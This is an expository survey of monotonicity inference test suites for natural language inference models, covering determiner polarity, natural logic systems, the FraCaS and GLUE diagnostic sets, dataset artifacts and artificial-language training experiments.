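# Monotonicity Test Suites for Neural Language Inference Models

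## Monotonicity inference and why models are tested on it

Monotonicity inference is reasoning by replacing a phrase in a sentence with a more general or more specific one. If no cats ran, then no small cats ran. If some small cats ran, then some cats ran. Whether the phrase can be made broader or narrower depends on the words around it, here "no" and "some", and such words can be nested several layers deep. Researchers have built suites of sentence pairs to test this kind of reasoning since the 1990s, and more recently have used them on neural networks. Some have drawn conclusions from the scores about whether neural networks reason compositionally, that is, whether they derive the meaning of a sentence from its parts and the way the parts combine. How far the scores support such conclusions depends on how the labels are produced and what data the models were trained on.

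### The inference task and its training data

The suites all use the natural language inference (NLI) format, in which a system receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides how the second relates to the first. In the three-label version, the answer is "entailment" if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is true, "contradiction" if the hypothesis must be false whenever the premise is true, and "neutral" otherwise. The two-label version merges contradiction and neutral into "non-entailment". According to MacCartney and Manning's *An extended model of natural logic*, the first three rounds of the annual Recognizing Textual Entailment competition used two labels and the fourth used three.

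The two-label version loses very little information for monotonicity, because a replacement in the wrong direction almost always produces a neutral pair. For example, "Some dogs ran" leaves open whether some small dogs ran.

Two crowdsourced corpora, SNLI and MultiNLI, became the standard training data for neural NLI models. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, the Stanford corpus. About 2,500 online workers read captions of photographs, without seeing the photographs, and wrote three new captions for each: one that was definitely true of the photograph, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as a true caption and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as a false one. SNLI contains 570,152 sentence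 pairs. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) used the same method to build MultiNLI, whose 433,000 pairs take their premises from ten genres, including fiction, telephone calls and government reports. Both corpora are still in use, for example as benchmarks in *Lost in Inference* (2024), a paper on what NLI is still good for now that large language models exist.

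### Upward and downward contexts

A determiner such as "every" or "no" takes two arguments. In "Every dog barked", the first argument is the noun phrase "dog" and the second is the verb phrase "barked". Each argument position has a direction.

"Every" is downward in its first argument, so if every dog barked, every small dog barked. It is upward in its second, so if every dog barked loudly, every dog barked. "Some" is upward in both arguments, and "no" is downward in both. "Exactly three" is neither upward nor downward in either argument. If exactly three dogs ran, it does not follow that exactly three animals ran, because a cat may have run too, or that exactly three small dogs ran, because one of the three may have been large.

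The rule fits in two lines. Let A and B be the sets of things that two phrases pick out, let A ⊆ B (every A is a B, as every puppy is a dog), and let f be the rest of the sentence, with a gap where the phrase goes:

- upward context: f(A) ⇒ f(B)
- downward context: f(B) ⇒ f(A)

Icard and Moss (2014), in *Recent Progress on Monotonicity*, define the same property for functions in general, not just linguistic ones. A function is monotone if it preserves the order of its inputs and antitone if it reverses that order. For example, 7 + x is monotone in x, and −x is antitone.

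The table gives the direction of each argument for common determiners. It draws on the profiles in Icard and Moss and on a similar list in *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?* (Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the MED test set.

| Determiner | First argument | Second argument |
| --- | --- | --- |
| every, all, each | downward | upward |
| some, a, several, at least *n* | upward | upward |
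| no, at most *n*, fewer than *n* | downward | downward |
| not every, not all | upward | downward |
| most | none | upward |
| exactly *n* | none | none |
| few | downward or none | downward |

The MED list marks "few" as downward in its first argument, while Icard and Moss give that position no direction. The choice depends on what "few" means. The inference from "few students smoke" to "few chemistry students smoke" holds if "few" means a small number, but fails if it means a small proportion, because the smokers could all be chemistry students. "Many" has the same problem. *Interleaving Logic and Counting* (2025) points to several distinct monotonicity inferences that "Many A are B" supports, some about sets and some about sizes. A suite that includes such words has to choose one reading, and a model that follows another will lose marks.

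Determiners are only one kind of monotonicity operator. Negation ("not", "never"), prepositions such as "without", verbs such as "deny" and "avoid", adverbs such as "hardly" and the conditional "if" also create downward positions. For example, if Tom hardly ever listens to music, he hardly ever listens to rock and roll.

### What happens when operators nest

The polarity of a position is its direction after every operator above it has taken effect. Icard and Moss describe an algorithm for finding it that goes back to the logician Johan van Benthem. The algorithm starts from the parse tree, marks the whole sentence with a plus, and works inwards. An argument in an upward position keeps the sign of the phrase that contains it, and one in a downward position gets the opposite sign. An argument in a position without direction gets no sign, and neither does anything inside it.

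Take "Some puppies which chased no cats ran".

1. The whole sentence gets a plus.
2. "Some" is upward in both arguments, so "puppies which chased no cats" gets a plus and so does "ran".
3. A relative clause narrows down its noun, and the combination is upward in both parts. "Puppies" and "chased no cats" therefore both keep the plus.
4. "No" is downward in both of its arguments, which here are "cats" and the act of chasing. Each gets a minus.

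In "Some puppies which chased no cats ran", "puppies" may become "dogs" and "cats" may become "small cats", and both changes together give "Some dogs which chased no small cats ran". *Do Neural Models Learn Systematicity of Monotonicity Inference in Natural Language?* (Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues, 2020) uses this pair to show how two simple patterns combine. The verb "chased" is also in a downward position, even though it stands before "no", so it may become "chased away". Polarity depends on syntax, so reading from left to right and flipping the sign after each "no" would give "chased" the wrong polarity.

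When a phrase is under two downward operators, the reversals cancel. In "Not all new workers joined for a dinner", the word "not" is downward, so "all new workers joined for a dinner" gets a minus. "All" is downward in its first argument, which turns the minus on "new workers" back into a plus. The sentence therefore entails "Not all workers joined for a dinner". Without "not", deleting "new" is not a valid inference, since all new workers may have joined while some old ones did not. The second argument of "all" is upward, so "joined for a dinner" keeps its minus and can be made narrower. The original sentence therefore also entails "Not all new workers joined for a French dinner".

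Icard and Moss give the example "No aardvark without a keen sense of smell can find food". The phrase "keen sense of smell" is under "a", which is upward, and under "without" and "no", which are both downward. The two reversals cancel, so the phrase is in an upward position, and removing "keen" gives a sentence that follows from the original. As long as no "exactly" or "most" intervenes, a phrase is in an upward position if the number of downward positions between it and the top of the sentence is even, and in a downward position if the number is odd.

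### Natural logic

Systems that reason this way, without first translating sentences into a formal language, belong to a tradition called natural logic. MacCartney and Manning trace it from Aristotle's syllogisms through the medieval scholastics and Leibniz to van Benthem and Víctor Sánchez Valencia, who turned polarity marking into a proof system, the monotonicity calculus, around 1990. The calculus handles more general and more specific phrases but cannot express that two things exclude each other, so it cannot derive "Stimpy is not a poodle" from "Stimpy is a cat".

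MacCartney and Manning's own model fills that gap. It distinguishes seven relations between phrases, including equivalence, entailment in either direction and two kinds of exclusion. It then converts the premise into the hypothesis one edit at a time. The Stimpy example takes three edits. Changing "cat" to "dog" gives a sentence that excludes the premise. Inserting "not" gives one that the premise entails. Narrowing "dog" to "poodle" under "not" preserves the entailment.

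A later system, *MonaLog* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2019), applies the core of the method with little machinery. It marks "every linguist swims" with arrows (up on "every", down on "linguist", up on "swims") and looks up a few facts, such as that semanticists are linguists and that swimming is moving. From these it generates "most linguists swim", "every semanticist swims" and "every linguist moves". If the hypothesis appears among the entailments or contradictions generated within two replacements, MonaLog gives it that label. Otherwise it answers "neutral". On SICK, a general NLI benchmark of about 10,000 pairs, MonaLog reached 77% accuracy, against 87% for the neural model BERT. On a version of SICK with corrected labels, 98.5% of its "entailment" answers were right. Its main limitation was that its replacement rules could not handle differences in sentence structure between premise and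 hypothesis.

### Neural models and the shortcuts they learn

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, which training changes until the outputs match the labels of the training examples. It contains no monotonicity arrows or list of determiners. Two designs recur in the monotonicity literature. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes a sentence one word at a time and updates a vector, a list of numbers, that summarises everything up to that point. BERT, which Google researchers released in 2018, is a transformer. It processes all the words at once, and each of its layers recomputes the vector for every word as a weighted mixture of the vectors for all the words. BERT's developers first trained it to fill in missing words in books and Wikipedia. Other researchers then fine-tune it, continuing its training on a smaller labelled dataset, such as MultiNLI, for the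 task they care about. Today's large language models are far larger transformers that can attempt the task from written instructions alone.

Ordinary text contains clues to polarity that a network trained on large amounts of it could learn from. Words such as "any" and "ever" occur mostly in downward contexts, which is why "No one found any evidence" is good English and "Everyone found any evidence" is not. Icard and Moss report that in 2009 Cristian Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues used this link to identify downward operators in a corpus automatically, with a precision of 80%.

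Models can do well on the labelled NLI data, however, with much cruder strategies. Workers who have to write a true sentence quickly tend to drop details. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) found that 8.8% of the entailed hypotheses in SNLI consist entirely of words from the premise, against 0.2% of the others. Workers who have to write a false sentence often use negation, so "nobody", "no" and "never" are strong signs of contradiction. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that the phrase "nobody is" occurred only with the contradiction label.

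A model can exploit such habits without using the premise. The standard check is the hypothesis-only baseline, a classifier trained only on the hypotheses and their labels. If it scores higher than always guessing the most common label would, the wording of the hypotheses partly predicts the labels. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran this baseline on ten datasets, and it beat guessing on six. On SNLI it scored 69%, compared with 34% for guessing. The check is still used; *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) builds a hypothesis-only baseline from ELECTRA, a transformer.

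Models can also take shortcuts that use the premise. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. MultiNLI would encourage this shortcut, since they counted 2,158 training examples that fit the rule and only 261 that break it. They built test pairs from templates, which are fixed sentence patterns with slots for words. One pair has the premise "The doctors visited the lawyer" and the hypothesis "The lawyer visited the doctors". On pairs where the rule gives the wrong answer, the four models they tested, including BERT, mostly scored below 10%, with chance at 50%.

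### Why monotonicity makes a useful test

Downward contexts reverse the overlap rule. "No cats ran" entails "No small cats ran", although "small" is new, but "No small cats ran" does not entail "No cats ran", although the premise contains every word of it. MacCartney and Manning observed that most systems of their time penalised material added to the hypothesis and accepted deletions, which is right only for upward contexts. Treating negation as contradiction causes further errors, because so many downward sentences contain "no" or "not". A model with both tendencies should do well on "some" and badly on "no", so its overall score will depend heavily on the mix of the two in the suite. A suite therefore needs comparable numbers of upward and downward examples, with a separate score for each direction.

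Even a balanced suite can allow new shortcuts. Suppose it contains only "no" and "some", and its pairs differ only by adding or removing "small". A hypothesis with both "no" and "small" is then always entailed, and one with "no" but not "small" never is, so a hypothesis-only baseline could score perfectly. Adding pairs such as the premise "No small black cats ran" and the hypothesis "No small cats ran" removes this shortcut, because the same hypothesis now appears with both labels. Nesting also helps, because a rule like "if there is a 'no', reverse the answer" fails when there are two.

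The labels can also be computed. Given a grammar, a list of determiner profiles and facts such as "puppies are dogs", a program can write the sentences and determine the right answer at the same time. For SNLI, by contrast, Bowman and colleagues had five people judge each of some 57,000 pairs, and all five agreed on only 58% of them. *Natural Language Inference with Monotonicity* (Hu, Chen and Moss, 2019) describes a system that handles every monotonicity inference in the hand-built FraCaS suite and is deterministic after the initial parse. A computed label still depends on how the words are interpreted, and "few" can be interpreted in more than one way.

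Finally, monotonicity patterns combine without limit, so experimenters can use them to test neural networks for two general abilities, systematicity and productivity. Systematicity is the ability to handle new combinations of parts that are already understood. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made it central to the debate about neural networks in 1988. Someone who can infer "Several animals ran" from "Several dogs ran", and "Some dogs ran" from "Some small dogs ran", should easily infer "Several dogs ran" from "Several small dogs ran". Productivity is the ability to handle deeper nesting than in any earlier example, such as three relative clauses after seeing only one. An experimenter can leave chosen combinations or depths out of training and still know the right answers, because monotonicity determines them. Depth may matter for people too, since Icard and Moss cite work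 by Bart Geurts suggesting that people find valid syllogisms harder when they need two monotonicity steps rather than one.

Many of the suites serve as challenge tests, in which researchers take a model trained on general data such as MultiNLI and test it on a single phenomenon. A low score may mean that the model can't make the inference, or that the general data contained too few examples of it. To tell these apart, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) proposed in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* to fine-tune the model on a small sample of the challenge set and test it again. One set adds the phrase "and false is not true" to hypotheses to trigger the negation habit. Fine-tuning an LSTM-based model on 100 examples from this set closed more than 90% of the gap between its scores on the general and challenge data, so the low score was due mostly to the training data. On a set with spelling errors,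 the gap remained. Quick recovery can also mislead. The same model closed the gap on a set about numbers after 100 examples, but Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules score above 80% on that set, so the model had probably learned the set's quirks and very little arithmetic.

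## The FraCaS problems and the GLUE diagnostic set

Semanticists built the oldest of these suites in the mid-1990s to test programs that translate sentences into logical formulas and then reason with the formulas. FraCaS (Framework for Computational Semantics) was a European project that ran from January 1994 to March 1996, with groups in Amsterdam, Cambridge, Edinburgh, Saarbrücken and Stuttgart. Cooper, Chatzikyriakidis and Dobnik, in *Testing the FraCaS test suite*, list its aims, which included comparing the main theories of meaning and finding out how useful each was for implementation. The theories used different notations, so their formulas were hard to compare directly, but programs built on any of them can attempt the same questions about what follows from a sentence. The consortium's report of January 1996, *Using the Framework*, contains 346 such problems.

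Each FraCaS problem has one or more premises, a question and, in nearly all cases, an answer. One has the premise "An Irishman won the Nobel prize for literature", the question "Did an Irishman win a Nobel prize?" and the answer "Yes". The problems cover nine topics. Quantifiers have the most problems (80), followed by temporal reference (75) and ellipsis (55). The rest deal with plurals, anaphora, adjectives, comparatives, verbs and attitudes such as belief. A little over half of the problems, 192, have a single premise.

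### The machine-readable version

In *The FraCaS Textual Inference Problem Set*, MacCartney converted the suite into a machine-readable file. He kept the questions but put the problems into the NLI format by adding a declarative hypothesis to each. For example, "Did an Irishman win a Nobel prize?" also appears as "An Irishman won a Nobel prize".

In twelve problems he had to change a key word to keep the sentence grammatical, usually "any" to "some". One of these has the premise "No delegate finished the report" and asks whether any delegate finished it on time. The question became the hypothesis "Some delegate finished the report on time", and the answer is no. The problem relies on an ordinary downward inference, but a typical monotonicity pair would have the hypothesis "No delegate finished the report on time" and the answer "yes". A model that treats every "no" as a sign of contradiction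 gets the FraCaS version right.

The original answers are "Yes" in 180 problems, "Don't know" in 94 and "No" in 31. The remaining 41 are non-standard. MacCartney labelled most problems yes, no, unknown or undef. The first three labels correspond to entailment, contradiction and neutral. For the non-standard answers, he used his own judgement and added a flag. For example, one premise is that at most two tenors will give their fees to charity, and the question is whether any will. The consortium's answer is "At most two", which MacCartney marks undef.

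Some of the non-standard answers concern ambiguity. Problems 87 and 88 both pair the premise "Every representative and client was at the meeting" with the hypothesis "Every representative was at the meeting". The answer to 87 is "yes", on the reading where "every" covers the representatives and the clients separately, and the answer to 88 is "don't know", on the reading where it covers only people who are both. A system that gives one answer per input must get one wrong. Cooper and colleagues suggest that a system should only have to find one reading that makes the inference valid.

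### The quantifier problems

The 80 quantifier problems come in five groups of sixteen, and each group uses the same sixteen determiners in the same order, from "a" and "every" to "at least" and "at most" with a number. The first group tests conservativity. A determiner Q is conservative if "Q As are Bs" means the same as "Q As are As who are Bs". For example, "Some great tenors are Swedish" implies that there are great tenors who are Swedish. These problems do not test monotonicity, because they do not replace any phrase with a more general or more specific one.

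The other 64 do. This table shows how the answers in MacCartney's file are distributed:

| Group | Yes | Unknown | No | Undef |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conservativity | 12 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Second argument made broader | 12 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Second argument made narrower | 2 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| First argument made broader | 5 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| First argument made narrower | 6 | 7 | 1 | 2 |

Two problems from the second row show the pattern:

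- "Some delegates finished the survey on time." Did some delegates finish the survey? Yes.
- "No delegate finished the report on time." Did no delegate finish the report? Don't know.

Many of the problems have an extra premise that states the fact about word meaning needed to solve them. In one, the premises are that a Swede won a Nobel prize and that every Swede is a Scandinavian, and the question is whether a Scandinavian won one. A system can solve it without knowing anything about Sweden. Of the 64 monotonicity problems, 24 have more than one premise, and researchers drop these when they convert the suite to the usual format of one premise and one hypothesis.

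A system can do fairly well on the monotonicity problems without looking at the determiner. If it answers "yes" whenever the hypothesis is broader than the premise and "unknown" whenever it is narrower, it gets 36 of the 60 problems with a defined answer right, or 60%.

"Many" and "few" can refer to a number or to a proportion, and the consortium read "many" as a large proportion and "few" as a small number. It therefore marked as unknown whether many delegates obtained interesting results, given that many British delegates did. MacCartney calls this answer "dubious" because he takes "many" to mean a large number. The consortium accepted the inference from few committee members being from southern Europe to few female members being from there. Yanaka and colleagues list "many" as upward in both arguments, which agrees with MacCartney's reading.

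At least one label looks like a mistake. In problem 69, one premise is that the residents of western countries can travel freely within Europe, and the conclusion is that the residents of major western countries have the right to live in Europe. The answer is "yes", but no premise connects travelling freely with a right to live somewhere.

### How systems have scored on FraCaS

The consortium published the problems without system scores. More than a decade later, MacCartney and Manning (2007), in *Natural Logic for Textual Inference*, reported the first results for any system. They used 183 of the problems, leaving out 12 that lacked a hypothesis or a clear answer and 151 with several premises, which would have required a search their program did not do.

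Their program, NatLog, already worked edit by edit, like their later model. One problem goes from "An Irishman won a Nobel prize" to "An Irishman won the Nobel prize for literature". NatLog makes two edits:

1. It replaces "a" with "the", which it treats as making no difference.
2. It inserts "for literature" in an upward position. This makes the sentence more specific, so the entailment runs from the hypothesis to the premise and not the other way.

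The combined result is "unknown", which is the right answer.

NatLog got 84% of the 44 quantifier problems right and 60% of all 183. Always answering "yes" would have scored 56% on the full set. The overall score was lower largely because the full set includes topics the program did not try to model, such as ellipsis, where it scored 28%. It also got only 2 of the 21 problems whose answer was "no". Some of its errors with adjectives came from assuming that dropping a modifier always gives a more general phrase, which fails for "former student" because a former student is not a student. MacCartney and Manning note that this was not a proper evaluation on unseen data. They trained NatLog on 69 problems of their own, none from FraCaS, but focused development on the sections where they expected it to do well. The later model reached 70% on the suite, with 89% precision.

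Hu and colleagues tested MonaLog on SICK because they wanted a larger test than FraCaS. In *Natural Language Inference with Monotonicity*, Hu, Chen and Moss ran a similar system on the quantifier section of FraCaS, including the problems with several premises. It had perfect precision, and its accuracy was comparable to that of earlier systems.

Chatzikyriakidis used Coq, a program that checks formal proofs, on almost 30% of the suite. Cooper and colleagues report a score of 100% on the quantifier problems he covered. A person translated each sentence into a formula by hand, so the score measures the logic but not the translation from English, where a program is most likely to go wrong.

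Researchers testing neural networks have tended to include the FraCaS problems in larger collections such as MED. The GLUE diagnostic set, which is small and expert-written, is the better source for separate monotonicity scores.

### The GLUE diagnostic set

GLUE is a benchmark of nine English language-understanding tasks, most of them built from existing datasets. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) added a small set of hand-written NLI examples to it for analysing errors. They based the set's list of phenomena roughly on FraCaS but wrote the examples differently. They searched news, Reddit posts, Wikipedia and academic papers for sentences they could easily adapt to show a phenomenon, and edited each one in two ways to make a pair. They then labelled each pair twice, with each sentence in turn as the premise.

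In one pair, the timing of a meeting "has not been set" in one sentence and "has not been considered" in the other. If nobody has considered the timing, nobody has set it, so the second sentence entails the first, but the reverse inference is neutral. A model that relies only on word overlap would give both directions the same label.

Sources give different sizes for the GLUE diagnostic set. Wang and colleagues report 1,100 examples, which is presumably a rounded figure, since the TensorFlow dataset catalogue lists 1,104 in the released file and a survey by AL Jallad, Ghneim and Rebdawi (2025) gives the same number. Yanaka and colleagues, who took 93 monotonicity examples from the set, give its total as 1,650, which is probably a mistake.

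Examples tagged for monotonicity are labelled "Upward Monotone", "Downward Monotone" or "Non-Monotone". Wang and colleagues tagged only some of the examples that involve monotonicity, because almost every inference based on replacing a phrase involves it, and tagging them all would have made the category meaningless.

The GLUE paper checked the diagnostic set for the wording shortcuts that affect crowdsourced data, using two hypothesis-only classifiers, one trained on SNLI and one on MultiNLI. The classifiers scored 32.7% and 36.4% on the set, close to chance for three labels.

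Wang and colleagues then tested 17 models from the generation just before BERT, most of them based on LSTMs. Because the three labels are not equally common, they scored models by the correlation between predicted and correct labels, where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. Six NLP researchers averaged 80 on 100 of the examples. The best model scored 28 on the full set, and scores on the downward examples ranged from −11 to 12. Most models did well on examples with universal quantifiers, often scoring around 70, but Wang and colleagues found that relying on words such as "all" was often enough to answer them correctly.

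Attention compares each word of one sentence with each word of the other. In their errors on downward examples, models that use attention detected that a word had been deleted or replaced by a more general one, but treated this as a sign of entailment, as if every position were upward. The crude strategy that gets 60% on FraCaS has the same flaw.

The 17 models got only six different scores on the downward examples, and adding attention to the simplest LSTM-based model lowered its score from 12 to −3. With so few examples, a handful of changed answers could account for that drop.

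### Two meanings of "upward"

Yanaka and colleagues point out that FraCaS and GLUE use "upward" differently. In FraCaS, a problem is upward if the hypothesis replaces a phrase in the premise with a broader one. In GLUE, a problem is upward if the replaced phrase is in an upward context, whether the new phrase is broader or narrower.

FraCaS puts the problem that goes from "No delegate finished the report on time" to "No delegate finished the report" under "upwards on second argument", because dropping "on time" makes the verb phrase broader. Under the GLUE convention it is a downward example, because "no" creates a downward context. A system that accepts every broadening gets 12 of the 16 problems in that FraCaS group right. It misses the four with "no", "few", "neither" and "at most ten", the only downward determiners in the group. Its 75% "upward" score would hide the fact that it fails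 every downward context. Yanaka and colleagues sorted the FraCaS problems by the GLUE convention before adding them to MED.

### What 37 or 93 items can support

Yanaka and colleagues found 37 usable single-premise monotonicity problems in FraCaS and 93 in GLUE. If a model answers each item correctly with probability p, the 95% margin of error on its score over n items is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). The table gives this margin for a score of 50% and two other measures of how informative a test of each size is.

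| Items | Effect of one answer | Margin at 50% | Highest error rate compatible with a perfect score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 37 (FraCaS) | 2.7 points | ±16 points | about 8% |
| 93 (GLUE) | 1.1 points | ±10 points | about 3% |
| 1,104 (all of GLUE's set) | 0.1 points | ±3 points | about 0.3% |

A model that scores 60% on the FraCaS items could easily be guessing between two labels. The margin of error is even wider when comparing two models. With 37 items, it is about 23 points for the difference between two scores near 50%, if the models' errors are independent. Reducing the margin for a single score to 5 points takes almost 400 items, and reporting a separate score for each direction takes that many in each.

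These margins are probably too optimistic, because the formula assumes that the items are independent. Three of the FraCaS problems about Europeans differ only in whether they use "every", "all" or "each", so a system that solves one can probably solve the others. GLUE's examples come in pairs that use the same two sentences. The formula also doesn't measure how well the items represent English. FraCaS has one problem for each combination of determiner and kind of change, and its sentences repeatedly mention delegates and commissioners. AL Jallad and colleagues likewise conclude that the suite is too small to extrapolate from.

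Small sets can still expose large, consistent failures. A model that guesses at random between two labels has about a one in a thousand chance of getting ten downward items in a row wrong, so such a run points to a real bias. Wang and colleagues intended their set for this kind of error analysis. They advise comparing different models on the same category rather than one model's scores across categories, because the choice of examples in each category is somewhat arbitrary. By that standard, GLUE alone cannot establish that a model handles upward contexts better than downward ones.

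The small size of FraCaS mattered less for the programs its consortium had in mind. A natural logic system has a rule for "no", and once it has parsed the sentence correctly, the rule works for "plumbers" as well as "delegates", so one problem per rule is a reasonable check. A wrong answer usually leads to the missing rule. A neural network may handle "no" correctly with "delegates" but not with "plumbers", so testing it takes many sentences for each determiner. Researchers therefore turned to grammars that could generate such sentences by the thousand.

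## Artificial languages and the question of a fair test

A grammar that generates test sentences can also generate training sentences, so researchers can train a network from scratch on an artificial language and know exactly which words and patterns it has seen. If the network fails, the cause can't be the habits of SNLI's caption writers, but it could still be the choice of training examples. Most of the disagreement about these experiments is over whether the training data gave the networks that failed enough information to succeed.

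### Bowman's toy languages

Bowman (2013), in *Can recursive neural tensor networks learn logical reasoning?*, built about 12,000 pairs of very short sentences from 41 nouns, adjectives and verbs, six quantifiers and a few logical words such as "not". He removed tense, agreement and the verb "to be", which produces sentences like "some puppy French" or "all dog bark" and leaves little room for errors other than in the inference. Each pair's label is one of the seven relations from MacCartney and Manning's natural logic. These relations hold between sets, and each sentence is treated as the set of situations in which it is true.

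| Relation | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| equivalence | the sets are the same | couch, sofa |
| entailment | the first lies inside the second | crow, bird |
| reverse entailment | the second lies inside the first | bird, crow |
| negation | no overlap, and together they cover everything | human, nonhuman |
| alternation | no overlap, but something is in neither | cat, dog |
| cover | they overlap, and together they cover everything | animal, nonhuman |
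| independence | none of the above | hungry, hippo |

"Some dogs bark" and "no dogs bark" are in the negation relation, because exactly one of them is true. "Most dogs bark" and "no dogs bark" are in the alternation relation, because both are false if only a few dogs bark. The three-label format treats both pairs as contradictions.

Bowman's tree-structured network starts with a vector for each word and merges two vectors into one at each branch of the parse tree. For example, it merges "some" and "dog" into a vector for "some dog", which it then merges with "bark". It uses the same learned function for every merge, and a further layer compares the two sentence vectors and picks a relation. The network receives the parse tree with each sentence, so it doesn't have to infer the structure.

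Bowman sorted the pairs into about 200 groups, each containing variants of one inference. For example, one group pairs "most x bark" with "no x bark" for every available x. When he trained on 85% of each group and tested on the rest, the network got every answer right. He then chose three target groups, each contrasting two quantifiers, and withheld them from training along with varying amounts of similar data. The table gives accuracy on the target group.

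| Withheld from training | "most" / "no" | "two" / "all" | "some" / "no" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The target group only (SET-OUT) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Also the same pattern with other words for "bark" (SUBCLASS-OUT) | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Every pair that contrasts the two quantifiers (PAIR-OUT) | 93.6% | 94.7% | 0% |

The scores are mostly all or nothing because every pair in a group has the same label, so each score reflects something close to a single decision. On "two" and "all", the network went from 0% to 100% when Bowman withheld more data. This result is hard to explain and suggests that three targets are too few to support a general conclusion.

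On "some" and "no", the network nearly always answered "alternation" when the right answer was "negation". Bowman points out that MacCartney's logic could not derive negation either if no training pair contrasted "some" with "no". This would explain the PAIR-OUT result, but in the SET-OUT experiment the network had seen "some x European" paired with "no x European" and still failed on "bark". The error would disappear in the three-label format.

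Bowman, Potts and Manning (2014), in *Recursive Neural Networks Can Learn Logical Semantics*, followed this up with larger experiments on two tree-structured networks, a plain one and a more powerful "tensor" version that also multiplies the two vectors together when merging them. One experiment used pairs of formulas built from "and", "or" and "not". The training formulas had at most four of these operators and the test formulas up to twelve. Both networks scored above 98% on short formulas, and their accuracy fell gradually as the formulas grew beyond the training length. The tensor version's accuracy fell faster, which suggested to Bowman and colleagues that it had learned many specific tree shapes and less about how to combine parts in general.

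Another experiment tested monotonicity, using ten quantifiers, five nouns, four verbs and "not". After training on 27,000 pairs, the plain network scored 99.2% on 7,000 test pairs and the tensor version 99.7%. The paper concluded that such networks can learn to reproduce logical inference from training sets of reasonable size. However, a baseline that ignores word order and only adds up the word vectors scored 93.9%, so most of the test did not require composition.

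### What a random split leaves open

Sara Veldhoen and Willem Zuidema, of the University of Amsterdam, replicated the quantifier result and then questioned it in *Can neural networks learn logical reasoning?* (in Dobnik and Lappin, 2017, *Proceedings of the Conference on Logic and Machine Learning in Natural Language*). Their version of the plain network scored between 98.9% and 99.5% on held-out data. When they projected its sentence vectors into two dimensions, the sentences clustered by quantifier, but no relation corresponded to a single direction or distance. Entailment, for instance, looked different for different pairs of quantifiers.

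Veldhoen and Zuidema suspected that the network had learned a separate rule for each combination of quantifiers. Bowman and colleagues had divided the sentences at random, so almost every test pair closely resembled a pair in the training data. A network that has seen the label for "All warthogs walk" and "Some mammals move" can correctly label "All turtles walk" and "Some reptiles move" without knowing how "all" and "some" are related in general.

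To test this, they needed inferences with no close relatives in training. They found them in De Morgan's laws for quantifiers:

- "All dogs bark" = "No dogs don't bark"
- "All dogs don't bark" = "No dogs bark"
- "Not all dogs bark" = "Some dogs don't bark"
- "Not all dogs don't bark" = "Some dogs bark"

In this language, "all dogs don't bark" means that no dogs bark. MacCartney's rules cannot derive such equivalences, so Bowman and colleagues' data did not include them. Veldhoen and Zuidema generated all 160 such pairs, and the trained network recognised the equivalence no more often than chance. They concluded that the network had generalised across nouns and verbs but probably not across quantifiers.

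An obvious objection is that the training data used the label "equivalence" only for a sentence paired with itself, so a network could fit the data perfectly by reserving the label for identical sentences. Zuidema's later work was more positive. In *Siamese recurrent networks learn first-order logic reasoning and exhibit zero-shot compositional generalization*, Mul and Zuidema (2019) labelled pairs of logical formulas with a theorem prover and found that recurrent networks could learn to recognise the entailment relations between them.

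### A definition of fairness

Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, wanted to be certain that any failure was due to the network. They define fairness in terms of a very simple learner. Suppose a problem can be solved by working up a tree in which each node applies a function to the values of the nodes directly below it. In arithmetic, the values are numbers and the functions are operations like addition. The learner receives the tree and, for each training example, the correct value at every node. For each node, it memorises which output goes with which inputs. To solve a new example, it looks up the value of each node, from the bottom of the tree to the top.

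A training set is fair if this learner then gets every example right. The following condition guarantees it:

*For every node above the bottom level, and every input that the node's function can receive, at least one training example gives the node that input.*

Their smallest example has eight sentences of the form "A ⇒ B", which means "if A then B" and is false only when A is true and B is false. A is "true" or "false", and B is "true", "false", "not true" or "not false".

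| Training sentence | Value of B | Whole | Test sentence | Value of B | Whole |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| true ⇒ false | false | false | true ⇒ not true | false | false |
| true ⇒ not false | true | true | true ⇒ true | true | true |
| false ⇒ not true | false | true | false ⇒ not false | true | true |
| false ⇒ true | true | true | false ⇒ false | false | true |

The arrow can take four combinations of truth values, and the training sentences contain all four. "Not" appears with both "true" and "false" in training, and so does the absence of "not", which Geiger and colleagues treat as an operator that changes nothing. The training data therefore determine the truth value of every test sentence. For "true ⇒ not true", the learner has memorised from the third training sentence that "not true" is false, and from the first that "true ⇒ false" is false. Half the sentences are enough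 because the arrow's result depends on the truth value of B, not its wording. If the third training sentence were missing, "not" would never appear with "true", and the learner could not evaluate "not true".

### Comparing two quantifiers at once

In Geiger and colleagues' version of natural logic, the premise and hypothesis form a single tree, with corresponding words side by side. The value at each node is the relation between two corresponding phrases, such as "large rock" in one sentence and "rock" in the other. If the two sentences have different quantifiers, the node must account for both. A *joint projectivity signature* is a table that does this. For two operators f and g, it is a function P with the following property:

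*If X and Y are in relation R, then f(X) and g(Y) are in relation P(R).*

"Animal" and "dog" are in the reverse entailment relation, since all dogs are animals. The signature for "every" and "some" turns reverse entailment into entailment, so "every animal" entails "some dog". If every animal runs, then some dog runs, assuming there are dogs. "Some animal" and "every dog" are in the reverse entailment relation, because if every dog runs, some animal does.

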